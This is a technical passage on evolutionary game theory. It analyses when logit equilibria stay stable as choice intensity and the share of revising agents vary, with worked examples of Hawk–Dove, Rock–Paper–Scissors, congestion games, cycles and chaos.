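At high intensity, a population game has a logit equilibrium near each of its regular Nash equilibria. Whether the population stays near one of them depends on the share α of agents who revise at once. If α stays fixed while the intensity β grows, strict equilibria remain stable but regular mixed equilibria become unstable, even those that attract the population from every starting point in continuous time. These remain stable in discrete time only if α shrinks as β grows, and the payoffs determine how fast it must shrink.

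### The multipliers

Move the population a small distance h away from a logit equilibrium x. The entries of h sum to zero because total shares stay constant. Agents who do not revise carry over a displacement of (1−α)h. Payoffs change by Ah, which changes the choice probabilities by βΣAh, where Σ = Diag(x) − xxᵀ as before. The next displacement is therefore

(1−α)h + αβΣAh.

If h is an eigenvector of ΣA with eigenvalue μ, the displacement changes each period by the factor

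1 − α + αβμ.

A game with n strategies has n − 1 of these multipliers. The term 1 − α comes from inertia, and the term αβμ comes from the revisers' response. The product βμ is the eigenvalue λ from the earlier sections.

With two strategies, μ = m·x(1−x), where m is the slope of strategy 1's payoff advantage in its own share x. With more strategies, multiplying row i of ΣAh = μh by h̄ᵢ/xᵢ and adding the rows gives

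μ = h̄ᵀAh / Σᵢ(|hᵢ|²/xᵢ).

The bar denotes the complex conjugate, which matters only if μ is complex. Since the denominator is positive, the payoff matrix alone determines which side of zero μ can lie on. Every μ is real if A is symmetric, and purely imaginary if A is antisymmetric, as in a symmetric zero-sum game.

### Raising the intensity with a fixed revision share

Near a strict equilibrium almost everyone plays the same strategy, so the entries of Σ are of order e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the payoff lost by switching to the next-best strategy. These entries shrink much faster than β grows, so βμ goes to 0 and every multiplier approaches 1 − α. The equilibrium is therefore stable for every α above 0 once β is large enough. In the standards game (π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂) at β = 10, βμ is 0.0014 at the equilibrium where nearly everyone uses standard 1. Under full revision, a small displacement shrinks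 by 99.9 per cent in one period. With α = 0.1 it shrinks by about 10 per cent, because only a tenth of the population has reconsidered.

At a regular mixed equilibrium, Σ does not vanish. Suppose that some direction h among the used strategies had μ = 0 in the limit. Then Ah would change the payoffs of all used strategies equally, and moving along h would give further states in which they tie. Regularity rules this out, so each of these μ tends to a non-zero number. The modulus of the multiplier is at least αβ|μ| − (1 − α), which exceeds 1 as soon as

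β > (2 − α)/(α|μ|).

The right-hand side is finite for every positive α, so every regular mixed equilibrium loses stability at some finite intensity. At high enough β, small displacements from the equilibrium grow in every direction among the used strategies.

In the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks earn 4(0.25 − x) more than Doves, where x is the share of Hawks, so βμ = −4βx(1−x). Under full revision, the equilibrium is stable as long as 4βx(1−x) is below 1. Combined with the logit condition, this puts the stability boundary at β = 1.07, where x = 0.372. Wang's contraction condition guarantees convergence for β < 1 in this game, so it leaves out only a small part of the stable range. At β = 10, βμ is −7.96, so if the share of Hawks is 0.1 percentage points above equilibrium, full revision makes the next share about 0.8 percentage points below it.

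Weak dominance gives an intermediate case. Take the game in which strategy 1 earns c(1 − x₁) more than strategy 2, and let y be the share that still plays strategy 2. Here βμ = −βcy(1−y). The logit condition sets βcy equal to ln((1−y)/y), so

βμ = −(1−y) ln((1−y)/y).

Since y falls roughly like ln(β)/β, the magnitude of βμ grows only like ln(β). But βμ still reaches −1, the stability limit when the whole population revises in each period, at βc = 5.87. With c = 1, βμ is −1.37 at β = 10, so the equilibrium is unstable under full revision. If only half the population revises in each period, it stays stable until β is about 75.

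A tie does not always cause instability. In the Safe–Risky game, player 1 is indifferent in the limit because player 2 almost never plays Right. Let s be the probability of Safe and q the probability of Right. The two eigenvalues are then

λ = ±2β√(s(1−s)q(1−q)).

Player 1 keeps mixing equally, but q falls exponentially, so λ goes to 0. At β = 5, λ is already ±0.034. The limiting equilibrium is not regular, and it is stable for every revision share.

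### What guarantees stability in continuous time

In continuous time the relevant eigenvalue is βμ − 1, so a large negative βμ only speeds up convergence, and instability requires some βμ to have a real part above 1. For two large classes of games, the population converges from every starting point at every intensity. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction unless the population is at rest.

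In a potential game, payoff differences are the slopes of a single function Φ, which need not be concave. Every single-population game with two strategies is a potential game, and so is every congestion game in which all users bear the same cost on a facility. Write p for the choice probabilities softmax(βπ(x)) and H for entropy. Along the logit dynamic, Φ(x) + H(x)/β changes at the rate

(1/β) Σᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ)(ln pᵢ − ln xᵢ).

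Both brackets have the same sign, so the sum is positive until x = p. This function therefore increases over time, and the population converges to the set of logit equilibria. If there are several, the starting point determines which one it reaches. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, prove the result for a broad class of payoff shocks, replacing entropy with a different penalty.

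Contractive games, in which strategies that gain users lose payoff on balance relative to the others, have an exact definition: any two states x and y satisfy

(y − x)·(π(y) − π(x)) ≤ 0.

For π(x) = Ax, this means that zᵀAz ≤ 0 for every z whose entries sum to zero. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) calls these games stable and the condition self-defeating externalities. Examples are traffic networks in which drivers slow each other down by unequal amounts, zero-sum games, and wars of attrition, in which two players wait for a prize and both lose payoff until one gives up. Many of these games have no potential function.

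A suitable Lyapunov function compares the population's current mixture with the best mixture it could choose at current payoffs. Let each mixture be worth its expected payoff plus entropy/β. The best one is p, and the shortfall of x equals 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of x from p. This shortfall can serve as the stored quantity S in the earlier passivity argument. Its rate of change is

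x'·π' − (1/β) Σᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ)(ln pᵢ − ln xᵢ).

As in that argument, the first term cannot be positive in a contractive game, so the shortfall shrinks until the population reaches a logit equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that there is only one such equilibrium, so the population converges to it from any starting state.

An evolutionarily stable state is a Nash equilibrium x* that earns more against every nearby state y than y earns against itself:

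x*·π(y) > y·π(y).

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in biology to describe populations that resist invasion by a few mutants. When payoffs are linear and every strategy is played at x*, the condition is equivalent to zᵀAz < 0 for every non-zero z whose entries sum to zero. The game is then contractive, and the result above holds at every β. The Hawk–Dove mixture is evolutionarily stable, since zᵀAz = −4 for z = (1, −1). In a two-strategy coordination game, zᵀAz is positive, so the mixed equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable.

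With nonlinear payoffs, the condition may hold only near x*, in which case it gives only local stability. If x* also satisfies the regularity condition that unused strategies earn strictly less, a theorem in *Lecture 8 Local Stability* shows that some neighbourhood of x* contains exactly one logit equilibrium for each small enough noise level 1/β. This equilibrium is stable in continuous time and tends to x* as β grows. The same shortfall serves as the Lyapunov function near an x* that uses every strategy.

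These results do not carry over to large steps. In a potential game, the population can overshoot the peak of Φ + H/β and land at a lower value. In a zero-sum game, it tends to circle the equilibrium, and a straight step tangent to the circle ends farther from the equilibrium. Each function is still useful for small steps because the error of a step is of order α², while the continuous-time improvement is of order α.

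### Imitation and logit choice at high intensity

Gavin and colleagues proved that for two-strategy games in continuous time, every logit equilibrium is stable in the high-intensity limit except the mixed one in coordination games. They point out that the replicator equation, which models imitation, gives the same classification. They find the agreement notable because the two learning rules are so different.

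The multiplier formula shows why the logit and replicator equations agree on stability at mixed equilibria. At a Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy, all payoffs are equal, so the right-hand side of the replicator equation, Σπ(x), has derivative ΣA. The eigenvalues of ΣA are therefore the limits of the μ in the logit multipliers. At high β, the sign of the real part of μ determines stability for both equations if that real part is nonzero. With α = κ/β, the logit multiplier tends to 1 + κμ, which is also the multiplier of the replicator equation solved in Euler steps of length κ.

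The agreement does not hold when the revision share α is fixed. Under the logit rule, every regular mixed equilibrium then becomes unstable as β grows, however unequal the strategies' shares. For imitation, the result depends on the discrete-time model. Hofbauer shows in *Game Dynamics* that one standard version, in which each share grows in proportion to relative payoff, gives a strictly increasing map for two strategies. The population therefore always converges in Hawk–Dove games. In another model compared in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, a mixed equilibrium can lose stability only if each of the two strategies has more than a third of the population.

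Gavin and colleagues also leave stability at finite β to future work, although their simulations suggest the same pattern. With two strategies, a graph of the logit response F(x) is enough to prove this pattern. F(x) is above the diagonal at x = 0 and below it at x = 1. If it crosses the diagonal three times, its slope βμ is below 1 at the outer crossings and above 1 at the middle one, so only the middle equilibrium is unstable in continuous time. In a coordination game the slope is never negative, so the outer equilibria are also stable in discrete time for every revision share.

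### How small the revision share must be

Suppose that an equilibrium is stable in continuous time, and write βμ = −βa ± iβb for a pair of eigenvalues. The stability condition from the first section becomes

α < 2(1 + βa) / [(1 + βa)² + β²b²].

If μ is real and negative, then b = 0 and the bound is 2/(1 + βa). For Hawk–Dove at β = 10, the bound is 2/8.96 = 0.223, so the equilibrium is stable if fewer than 22 per cent of agents revise in each period. As β grows, a tends to 3/4 and the bound approaches 2.67/β.

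If a is positive and b is not zero, the bound still falls like 1/β and is approximately 2a/[β(a² + b²)] for large β. If a = 0, the bound is 2/(1 + β²b²), which falls like 1/β². In the weak-dominance game it falls more slowly, like 2/ln(β). The table gives the largest revision share for which each equilibrium is stable. The next subsection covers the two Rock–Paper–Scissors games.

| β | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
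|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance (c = 1) | any | any | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Hawk–Dove | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| Rock–Paper–Scissors, win 2, loss −1 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.065 | 0.0045 |
| Rock–Paper–Scissors, win 1, loss −1 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.058 | 0.0006 |

These bounds concern small displacements. For two strategies, a simple condition also guarantees convergence from every start. The slope of the logit response is never below −β|m|/4, so the update is an increasing function of x if

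α(1 + β|m|/4) ≤ 1.

The population then approaches an equilibrium without overshooting. In Hawk–Dove this requires α ≤ 1/(1 + β), which is about 0.09 when β = 10.

With more strategies, a general result from Hofbauer applies. If a set attracts the solutions of a differential equation, then for small enough steps the discrete path from a nearby start ends up in a neighbourhood of that set. In a contractive game, the attracting set is the logit equilibrium and the result holds from every start. Near the equilibrium, the path converges because the multipliers have modulus below one when α is small. So for any finite β, there is a positive α for which the path converges from every start.

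At infinite β, no positive α is small enough to make the equilibrium stable. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, proves that regular evolutionarily stable strategies are stable under the best response dynamic, the continuous-time model in which revisers always choose a best response. But in discrete-time Hawk–Dove, where a share α switches to the best response each period, the share of Hawks jumps to about 0.25 + 0.75α if it starts just below x = 1/4 and drops to about 0.25 − 0.25α if it starts just above. The population never settles, but once it enters the range between these two values, it stays there. With α = 0.01 the range is 0.2475 to 0.2575, so instability at a small revision share can be hard to notice in the data.

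### Rock–Paper–Scissors

In the zero-sum version of Rock–Paper–Scissors, a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The uniform state is the only Nash equilibrium and the only logit equilibrium at every β. There, Σ multiplies any displacement whose entries sum to zero by 1/3, and A has the eigenvalues ±i√3 on these displacements. Hence βμ = ±iβ/√3, and the squared modulus of the multiplier is

(1 − α)² + α²β²/3.

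This is below 1, and the equilibrium is therefore stable, if α < 6/(β² + 3). Under full revision (α = 1), the condition becomes β < √3 ≈ 1.73. *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics* (Umezuki, 2018) identifies the loss of stability as a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a pair of complex multipliers moves outside the unit circle and a closed curve forms around the fixed point.

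Even when the equilibrium is stable, convergence can be slow. At β = 10, the modulus of the multipliers is smallest when α is 0.029, half the stability limit. Even then it is 0.985, so a displacement takes 47 periods to halve. In Hawk–Dove at the same intensity, the multiplier is zero when α = 0.112, and a small displacement almost disappears after one period.

The noise in logit choice makes stability possible here. At the same equilibrium, the replicator equation has eigenvalues ±i/√3, whose real part is zero, so a discrete step of any length h gives a multiplier with modulus above 1. Hofbauer uses this argument to show that two discrete versions of the replicator equation move away from the mixed equilibrium of a cyclic zero-sum game at every step size. Under the logit rule, revisers respond to a displacement without carrying it over, which adds −1 to the eigenvalue. As β grows, this −1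 becomes small relative to the rotation, so α has to fall like 1/β² to keep the equilibrium stable.

Larger rewards for winning make the game strictly contractive. With payoffs of 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, the eigenvalues are βμ = β(−1/6 ± i√3/2). Because the negative real part grows with β, the revision share has to shrink only like 1/β, rather than 1/β², to keep the equilibrium stable. At β = 100 the largest stable revision share is about seven times as high as in the zero-sum game. At β = 2 it is lower than in the zero-sum game, because the larger payoffs also strengthen the rotation.

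Cianfanelli and Como study a version in which a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie γ. With γ = 2, a strategy does better when more people play it, and the game is no longer contractive. At the uniform state,

βμ = β(2 ± i√3)/3.

In continuous time, the uniform state is stable while 2β/3 is below 1, that is, for β below 1.5. Under full revision, it is stable only for β below 3/√7 ≈ 1.13, where the modulus of βμ reaches 1. Between these two limits, stability in discrete time requires a small enough revision share, below 0.77 at β = 1.2 and below 0.20 at β = 1.4. Cianfanelli and Como's continuous-time simulations are consistent with the limit of 1.5, since the population converges to the uniform state at β = 1 and keeps cycling at β = 2.

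The full-revision limit is also 3/√7 in the game where a win pays 2 and a loss −1. Yet in continuous time that game is stable at every intensity, while the game with γ = 2 loses stability at 1.5. When everyone revises at once, stability depends only on the size of the total response, the modulus of βμ, which is the same in both games. The real part of βμ, which distinguishes self-defeating from self-reinforcing feedback, affects stability only when some agents keep their old strategies.

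Wang's condition is stricter than these limits. It guarantees global convergence for β < 1.15 in the zero-sum game and β < 0.76 in the game with γ = 2, both two thirds of the local limits. The bounds are lower because Wang's proof allows for the most responsive population possible, which is split between two strategies. A population split equally among three strategies responds only two thirds as strongly.

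### When two populations meet

If members of one population meet only members of another, mixed equilibria are much harder to stabilise. Neither population's payoffs depend on its own shares, so the diagonal blocks of ΣA are zero and the eigenvalues μ sum to zero. Unless all of them are purely imaginary, at least one has a positive real part, and the equilibrium becomes unstable at high β even in continuous time. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) show that such a game can be contractive only if the inequality that defines contractive games always holds with equality.

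For example, when two separate populations play each other near the Hawk–Dove mixture at high β, small differences between them grow, and one moves towards Hawk and the other towards Dove.

Zero-sum games are the main exception. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2005), in *Learning in perturbed asymmetric games*, study a family of continuous-time dynamics that includes the logit. They prove that a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is stable under every member of this family exactly when a linear change of payoffs can make the game zero-sum, and that it is then globally stable.

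Matching pennies shows what this requires in discrete time. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the even mixture λ = ±iβ, so the equilibrium is stable if

α < 2/(1 + β²).

When everyone revises in every period, the equilibrium is stable only for β < 1. At β = 10, it is stable only if fewer than 2 per cent of each population revise per period.

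Populations whose own shares affect their payoffs can do better. In Cianfanelli and Como's game with three facilities, the equilibrium is globally stable in continuous time at every noise level. At β = 100, the two eigenvalues largest in magnitude are −3.2 and −5.7, so the discrete update is stable only for α below 0.30, even though about 95 per cent of agents use their population's equilibrium facility.

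### Games in which the two kinds of time agree

Discrete time does not create extra instability in supermodular games. The strategies in these games have an order, such as low to high effort, and when others move up, every higher strategy gains relative to the one below it. The standards game is supermodular, and so is the game in which each pair's payoff depends on the lower of their two efforts. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) prove that in continuous time, almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium if the strategies are sufficiently linked.

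The ordering also prevents overshooting in discrete time. We can describe the population by the shares that play above strategy 1, above strategy 2 and so on. When any of these shares rises, none of them falls in the logit response, so the response's derivative has no negative entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the derivative then has an eigenvalue λ of greatest modulus that is a non-negative real number, ρ. All multipliers have modulus at most 1 − α + αρ, so the equilibrium is stable for every α if ρ < 1, which is also the condition in continuous time.

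In these games too, a regular mixed equilibrium is unstable at high intensity. Its largest eigenvalue grows without bound, and because ρ is positive, the equilibrium is unstable in continuous time as well as in discrete time.

### Memory and shrinking steps

The same update can describe people who all choose anew each period but have long memories. Let x(t) be their belief about how often others use each strategy. After each period they give weight α to what they have just seen and 1 − α to their old belief. Hofbauer calls this scheme geometric fictitious play when players best-respond. If they make logit choices instead, the thresholds above are upper limits on the weight given to the latest period. In zero-sum Rock–Paper–Scissors at β = 10, beliefs settle near the uniform state only if this weight is less than 5.8 per cent.

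In stochastic fictitious play, players weight all past periods equally, so the newest period has weight 1/t, which eventually falls below any positive threshold. In the same game at β = 10, it is below the threshold from period 18 on. Hofbauer and Sandholm contrast this process with a population whose individual revisions have a fixed size. They had earlier proved that fictitious play with random payoff shocks converges in zero-sum games, potential games and games with an evolutionarily stable state that uses every strategy. However, smaller steps cannot make the equilibrium stable when some βμ has a real part above 1.

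### Stability by type of equilibrium

The table gives the behaviour as β grows. Stability refers to small displacements from the nearby logit equilibrium, and the mixed equilibria are regular.

| Nash equilibrium approached | Continuous time | Discrete time, fixed α | Largest stable α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | stable | stable | any |
| Pure and weakly dominant, as in the example above | stable | unstable | about 2/ln(β) |
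| Mixed, all μ with negative real part (Hawk–Dove) | stable | unstable | proportional to 1/β |
| Mixed, all μ imaginary (zero-sum games) | stable | unstable | proportional to 1/β² |
| Mixed, some μ with positive real part (coordination) | unstable | unstable | none |

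## Cycles and chaos when the equilibrium is unstable

Shares near an unstable logit equilibrium move away from it, but they can't leave the simplex. If no other equilibrium attracts them, the population never settles. It may repeat a short cycle or circle the equilibrium along a closed curve, and in some games its behavior can be chaotic. The outcome depends on the number of strategies, the revision share α and how strongly past payoffs affect choices.

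### Full revision with two strategies

Suppose that each of two strategies becomes less attractive as more people use it, as in the Hawk–Dove game. If x is the current share of strategy 1 and everyone revises, the next share is the logit response F(x), which falls as x rises. A higher x therefore lowers F(x), which in turn raises F(F(x)), the share two periods later. So if the share is higher after two periods than at the start, it is higher still after four, and so on. Shares in even periods move in one direction and converge, and so do shares in odd periods. The population either settles or ends up alternating between two states, so chaos is impossible.

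*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that when payoffs are linear and the equilibrium is unstable, there is only one attracting cycle of period 2. The population converges to this cycle from every starting point except the countably many from which it lands exactly on the equilibrium.

On the two equally good roads, a lead of d for road 1 becomes −tanh(βd/2) the next day. In a cycle of period 2, the lead changes sign each day but keeps its size, so that size satisfies d = tanh(βd/2). This is also the equilibrium condition for two equally good standards. In the cycle at β = 4, the share of drivers on road 1 alternates between 2.1 and 97.9 per cent, which are the two outer equilibria of the standards game. Coordination games cannot cycle this way, because their F is increasing.

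### Partial revision

When only a fraction α of agents revise, the next share is (1−α)x + αF(x), the sum of a rising and a falling term. At high β, F is steep only near the mixed equilibrium p. The update therefore falls near p and rises farther away on both sides, so the argument used for full revision no longer applies.

The cycles are easy to calculate when β is so high that all revisers choose the better strategy. In a cycle of period 2, strategy 1 gains users in one period and loses them in the next. Its share alternates between

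(1−α)/(2−α) and 1/(2−α).

This is possible only if p lies between the two values. If p is below the lower one, the share of strategy 1 is still above p after one period of decline, so it keeps falling. In the Hawk–Dove game p is 1/4. With α = 1/2 the lower value would be 1/3, so no such cycle exists. Instead the share of Hawks goes from 4/7 to 2/7 to 1/7 and back to 4/7.

The table gives the stable cycles of the Hawk–Dove game at several intensities.

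| β | Share of Hawks, α = 1 | Share of Hawks, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000, 0.952 | settles at 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.000, 0.993 | 0.226, 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.280, 0.257, 0.344, 0.183, 0.559 |
| 100 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.143, 0.571, 0.286 |

Partial revision keeps the population stable up to β ≈ 3.5, compared with 1.07 under full revision, and makes the swings smaller, but it also allows chaos. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval is chaotic if it has a cycle of period 3. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close infinitely often and move apart infinitely often. A cycle of any other odd period above 1, such as the one at β = 10, also implies chaos in this sense.

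A typical population can still settle into a regular cycle when there is Li–Yorke chaos. At β = 100, both turning points of the Hawk–Dove update and almost every other starting point lead to the cycle of period 3. The chaotic paths start from a set of total length zero, but they can still make prediction difficult for a while, since other paths may follow them before reaching a cycle. At β = 10 and α = 1/2, two populations that start with 20.0 and 20.1 per cent Hawks have 47.7 and 31.9 per cent after 11 periods.

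### Memory loss in a congestion game

Bielawski and colleagues prove general theorems about a model in which drivers remember past delays. A continuum of drivers chooses between two roads, each with a delay proportional to its traffic. Every day, drivers update a score for each road by multiplying the old score by 1 − σ and adding the latest delay, then choose a road by applying the logit rule to the scores. The memory loss σ ranges from 0, when all past days count equally, to 1, when only the last day counts. The model is a simplified version of Experience-Weighted Attraction, a learning rule from experimental economics.

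Let x be the share of drivers on road 1, b its Nash equilibrium value and a the intensity of choice multiplied by total traffic. The model is then

x(t+1) = x^(1−σ) / [x^(1−σ) + (1−x)^(1−σ) exp(a(x−b))],

where x on the right is the current share. With complete memory loss, σ = 1, the powers of x disappear and the formula becomes the plain logit response under full revision.

For σ strictly between 0 and 1, the model is equivalent to partial revision. Let z be a weighted average of past traffic shares, with weight σ on the latest day. Because delays are linear, the difference between the scores is proportional to z − b, and the average follows

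z(t+1) = (1−σ)z(t) + σ/(1 + exp((a/σ)(z(t) − b))).

This is the logit update with revision share α = σ. The ratio a/σ corresponds to β|m|, where m is the slope of strategy 1's payoff advantage. The theorems therefore apply to every two-strategy game with linear payoffs in which strategies do worse as they spread, including the Hawk–Dove game.

If the equilibrium is locally stable, the population converges to it from every starting state except, when σ < 1, the two states in which all drivers use the same road. For every σ, the equilibrium is unstable for all a above some threshold. When a is very large, the behaviour depends on b. If b lies between (1−σ)/(2−σ) and 1/(2−σ), almost every path approaches a cycle of period 2. If b lies outside this interval, the map is chaotic, and the number of distinguishable paths grows by a factor of at least 1.618 per period.

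Memory loss therefore makes drivers start to oscillate at lower intensities, but it can also prevent chaos. For b = 0.4, the equilibrium loses stability at a = 8.3 when σ = 0, at 6.1 when σ = 1/2 and at 4.0 when σ = 1. But chaos at large a occurs only when σ is below 1/3. Simulations by Bielawski and colleagues are consistent with this. They find that chaos starts at a much higher intensity for σ = 0.25 than for σ = 0, and they find nothing more complex than a cycle of period 2 at σ = 0.5.

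### Imitative logit

With full memory, σ = 0, the model turns into imitative logit, also known as exponential or multiplicative weights:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ exp(βπᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(βπⱼ).

As in *Pulse in collapse*, choice depends on current shares as well as payoffs. The shares also act as a memory because they reflect all past payoffs. Like other imitation models, the rule does not move mixed Nash equilibria at any β. In the Hawk–Dove game, it makes the equilibrium unstable at β = 2.67.

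Plain logit under full revision cannot produce chaos in such a game, but imitative logit does at high intensity unless the equilibrium is an even split. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* proves this and also analyses a model in which agents copy others with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. This model can converge, oscillate or become chaotic, depending on the equilibrium's position and the step length.

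Even when imitative logit is chaotic, the long-run average share is predictable. In the congestion game, the log-odds of road 1 change by −a(x − b) each day. As long as the odds stay within fixed bounds, the deviations x − b average to zero in the long run, so the average share is b. Under plain logit, the average share can differ from the equilibrium share. In the Hawk–Dove cycle of period 3, the average share of Hawks is 1/3, although the equilibrium share is 1/4.

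### Rock–Paper–Scissors

With three strategies, the population can circle its equilibrium. In the zero-sum game at β = 10 and α = 0.1, a small displacement from the uniform state grows by 7 per cent per period and completes a turn in about 11 periods. Umezuki shows that the closed curve that forms at the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation is attracting. A population on this curve keeps circling but may never return to exactly the same state.

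Umezuki also finds an attracting cycle of period 3. It can coexist with the closed curve, with a second cycle of period 3 that is a saddle (attracting in some directions and repelling in others), and with an equilibrium that is either attracting or repelling. When several attractors coexist, the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. This coexistence ends at heteroclinic bifurcations, where paths appear that connect the points of the saddle cycle.

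A simple version of the game shows how a stable equilibrium and a stable cycle can coexist. Let a win pay 1, and a tie or a loss 0. Paper then earns the share of Rock, Scissors the share of Paper, and Rock the share of Scissors. Under full revision, the next shares are softmax(βx) moved one place along the sequence Rock, Paper, Scissors. Three such moves bring each strategy back to its original place. Any solution of

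x = softmax(βx)

therefore gives a cycle of period 3, unless it is the uniform state. This is the logit condition for a coordination game with three equally good standards. Besides the uniform state, it has solutions in which one standard is more common than the other two, and these appear in a fold at β ≈ 2.746. But the uniform state in Rock–Paper–Scissors is stable up to β = 3.

At β = 2.9, the stable cycle has 76.9 per cent of the population on one strategy and 11.6 per cent on each of the others, with the leading strategy changing from Rock to Paper to Scissors. A saddle cycle, in which the leading strategy has 38.5 per cent, lies between this cycle and the uniform state. A population close enough to the uniform state returns to it, while one with three quarters on Rock converges to the stable cycle. So with three strategies, local stability does not guarantee convergence from every start,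 although it does in the congestion game. In continuous time, the population in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game converges to the uniform state from every start at every β.

### The cycles at infinite intensity

Umezuki regards the cycle of period 3 as the counterpart of the cycling under the best response dynamic. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) analyse the discrete-time version of that dynamic in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*. The equilibrium attracts every path in continuous time, but in discrete time it repels nearby paths for every positive α. All paths except the one that stays at the equilibrium enter a band between two triangles around it. The band contains a stable cycle of period 3 for every α below 1, and stable cycles of periods 6, 9 and so on appear as α decreases.

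With α = 0.1, the cycle of period 3 is hardly visible, because the shares only rotate among 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. The cycle of period 15 is much larger, with each strategy's share peaking at 0.516. In the zero-sum game, the distance from the outer edge of the band to the equilibrium shrinks only like √α as α falls. Even at α = 0.01, the edge passes through a state with shares of 0.333, 0.387 and 0.280. By contrast, in the best-response version of the Hawk–Dove game, the share at α = 0.01 stays within 0.0075 of equilibrium.

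Gaivão and Peixe (2019), in *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics…*, prove that almost every path ends in one of finitely many cycles and give the exact number of cycles. In the zero-sum game, the only cycle has period 3 if α is above 0.607. There are three cycles at α = 0.2 and five at 0.1, and the number grows without bound as α goes to 0.

Suppose a win gives a payoff of w and a loss gives −l. If w > l, the number of cycles stays bounded as α shrinks, and for small α it is the largest integer below 3w/(w − l). For example, w = 2 and l = 1 give five cycles, however few agents revise at a time. This corrects Bednarik and Hofbauer, who wrote that more and more cycles emerge in this case too.

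These results also apply to the logit rule at high β. No state in a stable cycle lies exactly at a payoff tie, so for large enough β the logit choices in those states are almost the same as best responses. The logit update therefore has a stable cycle close to each of these cycles.

Gaivão and Peixe suggest looking for a game whose best-response update is quasi-periodic, meaning that it never settles into a cycle but is not chaotic either. Some Hawk–Dove games have this property. If x is the share of Hawks and p its equilibrium value, let

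u = (x − (1−α)p)/α.

Once the population is in the range where it stays, the update becomes

u(t+1) = (1−α)u(t) + 1 − (1−α)p, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more.

Gaivão and Peixe describe this map, called a contracted rotation, as the typical one-dimensional example. Its rotation number is the average number of turns per period. If the rotation number is rational, one cycle attracts every path. If it is irrational, no path repeats, and the limit points of each path form a Cantor set, a set with infinitely many gaps. For any given α, the irrational case occurs only at exceptional values of p.

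### Cycles in continuous time

Cycles can also arise without large revision steps. *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (Hommes and Ochea, 2012) shows that stable cycles can occur in continuous time with only three strategies. These cycles appear through a Hopf bifurcation, the continuous-time version of the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. The replicator equation cannot produce such cycles with three strategies.

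Rock–Paper–Scissors with heavy losses illustrates the difference. Let a win pay 1 and a loss −3. The uniform state is the only logit equilibrium, and its eigenvalues in continuous time are

β(1/3 ± 2i/√3) − 1.

The eigenvalues at the equilibrium have positive real part if β > 3, so nearby paths move away from it. But under logit choice, some revisers choose each strategy at every state, so paths that start at the edge of the simplex move inward. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded two-dimensional region like this one must approach a closed orbit if it cannot approach an equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, nothing keeps paths away from the edge, and they spiral outward, spending longer and longer near each corner.

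As β goes to infinity, the cycle becomes the Shapley triangle, named after Lloyd Shapley, whose 1964 example first showed that best-response learning can cycle forever. In this game, the shares at the triangle's corners are 69, 23 and 8 per cent.

In an earlier working paper, *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010), Hommes and Ochea find a four-strategy game in which repeated period doublings lead to chaos under a weighted version of the continuous-time logit dynamic.

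### Testing whether a cycle is stable

In games with many players or strategies, it is often unclear which of the possible cycles can persist. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides a test for continuous-time best-response dynamics and the replicator equation. The test describes a cycle as a repeating sequence of outcomes in which each player uses one strategy. Under best-response dynamics, accumulated payoffs change at a constant rate until some player switches, so one complete round multiplies a small displacement by a matrix, whose eigenvalues show whether the cycle is stable. The test runs in polynomial time. The paper also proves that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation.

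Some cycles can be shown to be stable without this calculation. In a graph of the game's outcomes, an arrow leads from one outcome to another whenever one player can change the first into the second and prefers the second. If the arrows lead around a cycle and none leads out of it, the cycle is stable whatever the size of the payoff differences. Shapley's example contains such a cycle, with six outcomes.

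The test starts from a given sequence, and the number of possible sequences can be very large. It also does not cover the logit rule at finite β, where noise can make an equilibrium stable and remove the cycle around it.

### Switching between forecasts

So far payoffs have depended only on the current or past shares of the strategies. In Hommes and Brock's market, payoffs depend on prices, which the producers' choices affect. Producers choose between buying a perfect price forecast and using the last price for free.

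Write q for the deviation of the price from its steady level and n for the share of producers who buy the forecast. Suppose that supply rises by s for each unit of expected price, and demand falls by d for each unit of actual price. Supply then equals demand when

q(t) = −[s(1−n)/(d + sn)] q(t−1).

If the forecast costs C, producers who buy it earn (s/2)(q(t) − q(t−1))² − C more than those who don't. At a steady price the forecast has no benefit, so the buyers' share falls to 1/(1 + e^(βC)). The steady price is stable if tanh(βC/2) < d/s. When supply responds more strongly to price than demand does, the steady price is unstable at high β. With s = 1.35, d = 0.5 and C = 1, it becomes unstable at β = 0.78. A free forecast would keep the price stable at every β, because half of the producers would use it even when the price was steady.

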